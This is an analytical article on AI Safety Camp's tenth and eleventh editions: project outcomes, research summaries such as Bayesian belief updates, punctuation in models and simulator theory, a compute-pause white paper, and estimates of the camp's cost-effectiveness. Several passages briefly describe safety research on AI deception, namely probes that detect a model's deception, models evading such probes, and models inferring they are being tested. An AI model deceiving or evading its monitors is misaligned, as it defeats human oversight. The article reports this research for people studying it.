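AI Safety Camp announced 32 projects for AISC10 and published 27 sets of results in September 2025, including research papers, a series of essays, a policy course and a street campaign. AISC11 is harder to judge because the camp, which announced 27 projects for it, does not seem to have published a collected list of results. More than seven months have passed since AISC11's final presentations, whereas the AISC10 list appeared a little over four months after that edition's presentations.

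### How did the AISC10 projects compare with their plans?

The categories below are the camp's own. Six projects dropped out, and the table shows their probable categories, based on where they appeared in the announcement.

| Category | Announced | With results |
|---|---|---|
| Stop/Pause AI | 5 | 4 |
| Evaluating risks from AI | 6 | 4 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 3 |
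| Preventing jailbreaks and misuse | 3 | 2 |
| Training aligned or helper AIs | 7 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 32 | 27 |

The six included Zheltoukhov's scaffolding proposal and Jan Batzner's plan for new tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The camp did not explain the gaps. Some leads may have failed to recruit a team, and others may have done the work without sending in a summary. Some losses are normal, since the camp told visitors before the final presentations of an earlier edition that a few projects "got cancelled".

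One team, Shivam Raval and three others, appears only in the results. They worked on AI control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it is working against its operators. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect deception. The probes did about as well as another language model asked to judge the text, and the team submitted the work to a workshop by mid-February.

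Both projects that had lacked a lead went ahead. The Stop AI campaign had planned video adverts that would reach a million people a week. Instead, Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner made short videos and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They reported talking to thousands of people.

Other research teams besides Imran's also changed their subjects. Alice Rigg had proposed to study bilinear models, a kind of network that is easier to interpret. Her team instead studied, among other things, whether a small language model plans ahead when it writes code, and found that it often improvised one word at a time. Lukasz Bartoszcze wanted to study how a model's safety varies between languages, but his team wrote an overview of representation engineering, which edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

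The change in Ellen's project matters more because of the dispute over his arguments. AI Safety Camp had advertised an uncontainability proof, but the published summary describes "a first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter and how fast the cost of control grows with them. It leaves open whether there is a theoretical basis to build on. This edition therefore did not produce the proof that might have changed Habryka's mind.

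Benjamin Kolb's team stayed close to its plan. An AI system that optimises as hard as it can for a slightly wrong goal may do a lot of damage, so "soft optimisation" limits how strongly it optimises. In one version, quantilization, the system samples from the better options that a trusted reference policy might choose, instead of always taking the best one. The team found only two suitable test settings, one in classical reinforcement learning and one with language models. Quantilization beat the usual method in both, which is encouraging, but two settings are a small sample.

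### Three papers and a series of essays

Imran's team asked whether larger language models change their minds more rationally. Suppose someone is about to name a favourite author, who is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and then mentions a preference for social observers. Bayes' theorem fixes how far the odds should move: by the ratio of how likely that remark is from an Austen reader to how likely it is from a Shakespeare reader. For two claims $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared

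$$\text{expected update} = \log \frac{P(x|c_1)}{P(x|c_2)}$$

with

$$\text{observed update} = \log \frac{P(c_1|x)}{P(c_2|x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

All the probabilities are those the model assigns to the relevant words. The two updates are equal in a perfect Bayesian. The team's score is the correlation between them over 6,460 cases.

All the models scored above zero, and larger ones nearly always scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested, with nearly 15 billion parameters, scored 0.74. Across all the models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

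This result is weaker than it may sound because the models updated too little, with a slope of only 0.48 between observed and expected updates even for that Qwen model. A correlation cannot detect this, because a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would get a perfect score. The larger models therefore update more consistently, but they are still far from ideal Bayesians. The team tested only pre-trained models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. It is also unclear whether the probability of a phrase is a good measure of what a model "believes".

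Imran and colleagues thought greater coherence would have mixed effects on safety. More coherent models would be easier to predict and instruct, but they would also be better at inferring things from small clues, including that someone is testing them.

Earlier research had suggested that language models use punctuation to store information. Another team, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), tested how much models depend on it in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" and then set parts of the models' internal activity to zero, one layer at a time. Punctuation is necessary in a layer if the model fails when only the activity at the full stops and question mark is set to zero, and sufficient if the model still answers correctly when everything else is.

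Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. The team also replaced the activity at the first full stop with activity from a different prompt. In DeepSeek's layer 4, this made the model answer according to the other prompt about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent in the layers before it. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. The team attributes this to the early layers moving information about a sentence into the full stop at its end.

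This matters for interpretability because a researcher who studied only GPT-2 could easily mistake its behaviour for a general fact about language models. The reason the models differ is less clear. Chauhan and colleagues suggested the length of text each model can handle, or Gemma's training to imitate a larger model (distillation). Their own method is another possible cause, since they retrained all of GPT-2's parameters but made only small additions to the other two models.

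Will Petillo led the simulator theory team, which worked on one of Kralisch's own interests. Petillo has also interviewed Kralisch about the theory on video. The team planned to write one blog post but wrote six, which it collected as *Simulators vs Agents*. The last, *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025), came out in July, more than two months after the camp ended.

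The first post, *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, distinguishes three ways of thinking about an AI system. An agent is best described by the outcomes it brings about, a tool by what it lets its user do, and a simulator by the patterns of whatever it models. For example, suppose one chess program has learned to imitate grandmasters and another has learned to win by trial and error. Both seem to be trying to win, but the imitator will also copy a grandmaster's likely mistakes.

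If language models are mostly simulators, a model may behave safely without being aligned, because it is simulating a character who behaves safely. It could then also simulate a deceptive one. A reader objected that simulators and agents are not alternatives, because a model trained on human writing simulates humans, who are agents. The team agreed that one system can be both, but argued that reinforcement learning pushes models towards being agents in their own right. After reading more of the series, the reader decided that the disagreement was mostly about terminology. The essays help to state which kind of system a safety argument assumes, but they do not establish how much of a current model's behaviour fits each description.

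The most finished product of the stop/pause side was the white paper on pausing AI, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Chips could have built-in limits or need a licence to keep running, a registry could track who owns them, and governments could restrict their export and production.

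The paper treats each control as a cycle of rules, enforcement and verification, and compares this to tax collection. A government sets the rates, employers withhold the money before paying wages, and auditors look for fraud afterwards. Most of the controls come from earlier work at MIRI, so the paper's main contribution is organising them.

The weak point is the limit on computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose computing power because it is measurable, and because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. But training methods keep getting more efficient, so a fixed limit allows stronger and stronger models. They suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of general ability with less computing power than before. But measuring general ability also requires tests, and some dangerous models could be trained before anyone updates the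 limit. Some of the hardware does not exist yet, and they acknowledge that they leave the politics unsolved.

### What is known about AISC11?

Judging by the summaries AI Safety Camp published in November 2025, eight of the 27 AISC11 projects were about campaigning, public communication or harm from AI products, two were about governance mechanisms, and 16 were technical or conceptual research. The remaining project had no summary. If Ellen looked after the first eight, Kralisch had at most 19, somewhat fewer than the ratio in earlier years would suggest.

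Some of the plans followed on from AISC10. Joel Christoph proposed to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, in which AI companies can misreport their activity and auditors sometimes miss it. The Pause Button needs that kind of test. Adrians Skapars wanted to find out when probes fail, including when a model tries to evade them. Jobst Heitzig planned to design agents that gently increase people's long-term power, which would give an agent a reason not to take power away from them. The agent would not need to know what each person wants, but it would need an accurate model of the world. The results of these projects are not yet public.

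More is known about the people. Seven members of AISC10 teams came back to lead or co-lead six AISC11 projects:

- Manuela García Toro went from a project on growing the campaign group PauseAI to one on the psychological risks of chatbots.
- Sean Herrington, from the simulator team, set out to find the smallest set of assumptions that would imply human extinction from AI.
- Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris had worked on an overseer that checks an AI agent's plans against its user's values. They proposed to study how misalignment and poor security make each other worse.
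- Ihor Kendiukhov, from Imran's team, proposed to test control methods as models become more capable.
- Kuil Schoneveld took over Autostructures, a project on AI interfaces for research, which he had joined the year before. It was one of three AISC11 tracks that Groundless Alignment offered.
- Ananthi Al Ramiah moved from the Pause Button to a project on how the public can influence the use of AI.

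Kralisch led Imran at AISC8, Imran led Kendiukhov at AISC10, and Kendiukhov then led a team of his own. At least four AISC10 leads also led again, so people from the previous edition led at least ten of the 27 projects.

The camp can evidently train some of its own future leads, which it needs to do to run without established mentors. But the AISC10 results list about 140 people who were not leads, and only about one in 20 of them became leads a year later. Becoming a lead is also weak evidence of whether people go on to do useful work outside the camp.

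### Would participants have entered the field anyway?

In its appeal for AISC12, AI Safety Camp said it has kept helping participants produce research, get jobs and start organisations. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's listing for applicants, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gives totals of 43 jobs and 10 organisations. Much of this happened before Kralisch joined. By January 2024 the organisers could already list at least 22 jobs, excluding internships, and eight organisations with alumni among their founders.

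Arb Research included that earlier list in its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), where it also tried to go beyond such totals. The camp commissioned the report, and two of Arb's directors are alumni, but the main author, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. Of the 101 participants in AISC4 to AISC6, he found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight people, or 7.9 per cent of the participants, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

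Holton settled on a rate of 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. The cost per new researcher then depends on the cost of the edition, for which he considered budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 for 100 participants.

| Budget | 10 per cent become researchers | 5 per cent become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The camp's well-known figure of $12,000 to $30,000 is the middle of this range. Holton compared it with the $53,000 a year that the Long Term Future Fund typically paid for someone to train in AI safety, and concluded that the camp was good value.

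Holton's survey also allows a more pessimistic estimate. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If nobody else among the 249 alumni would have said so, the rate is 1.6 per cent, and the same budgets give a cost of about $37,000 to $187,000 per researcher. Holton reasonably considered this too conservative, since some non-respondents probably benefited too.

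None of these figures come from a comparison with similar people who did not attend. Everyone who applies to the camp has already heard of AI safety and wants to try it, so some of Holton's eight would probably have entered the field without the camp. Many people also attend several programmes, each of which could count the same person as a success. One alumnus described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, and then attending MATS, a selective programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors.

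The estimate is also hard to apply to AISC10 and AISC11 because Holton's sample ended with AISC6, before the camp grew and turned to less experienced research leads. AISC11's planned budget is close to the cheaper of Holton's two cases, but nobody has measured how many participants become researchers because of the new format.

Some participants have described what difference the camp made to them. In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), a researcher at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, said there was a good chance they would never have entered the field without AISC6. Another alumnus thought the camp less valuable than MATS, but about 50 times cheaper. Erik Leklem, who was on Al Ramiah's team at AISC11, wrote that the camp had played a big part in his move from a US government career in national security to full-time work on AI safety.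 People who gained little have less reason to write such comments, though Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining and could have learned more elsewhere.

Linsefors argues that the camp is worthwhile because programmes like MATS take the strongest applicants and leave out hundreds of people worth training. The camp has a lower bar and needs only a few hours a week, so it can help people move from reading about AI safety to working on it. She said many would otherwise have taken that step later or not at all. If the camp only brings someone into the field a year early, it still adds a year of work, which Holton's count of new researchers would miss.

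But she did not know how well the camp's most successful alumni, who may account for most of its value, would have done without it. She had asked Arb to interview them for a second report, but Arb does not seem to have published one. The camp could also follow up its rejected applicants. AISC10 had far more applicants than places, so research leads must have nearly chosen some of the people they rejected. If most of those people now work in AI safety too, the camp made less difference than its alumni believe.
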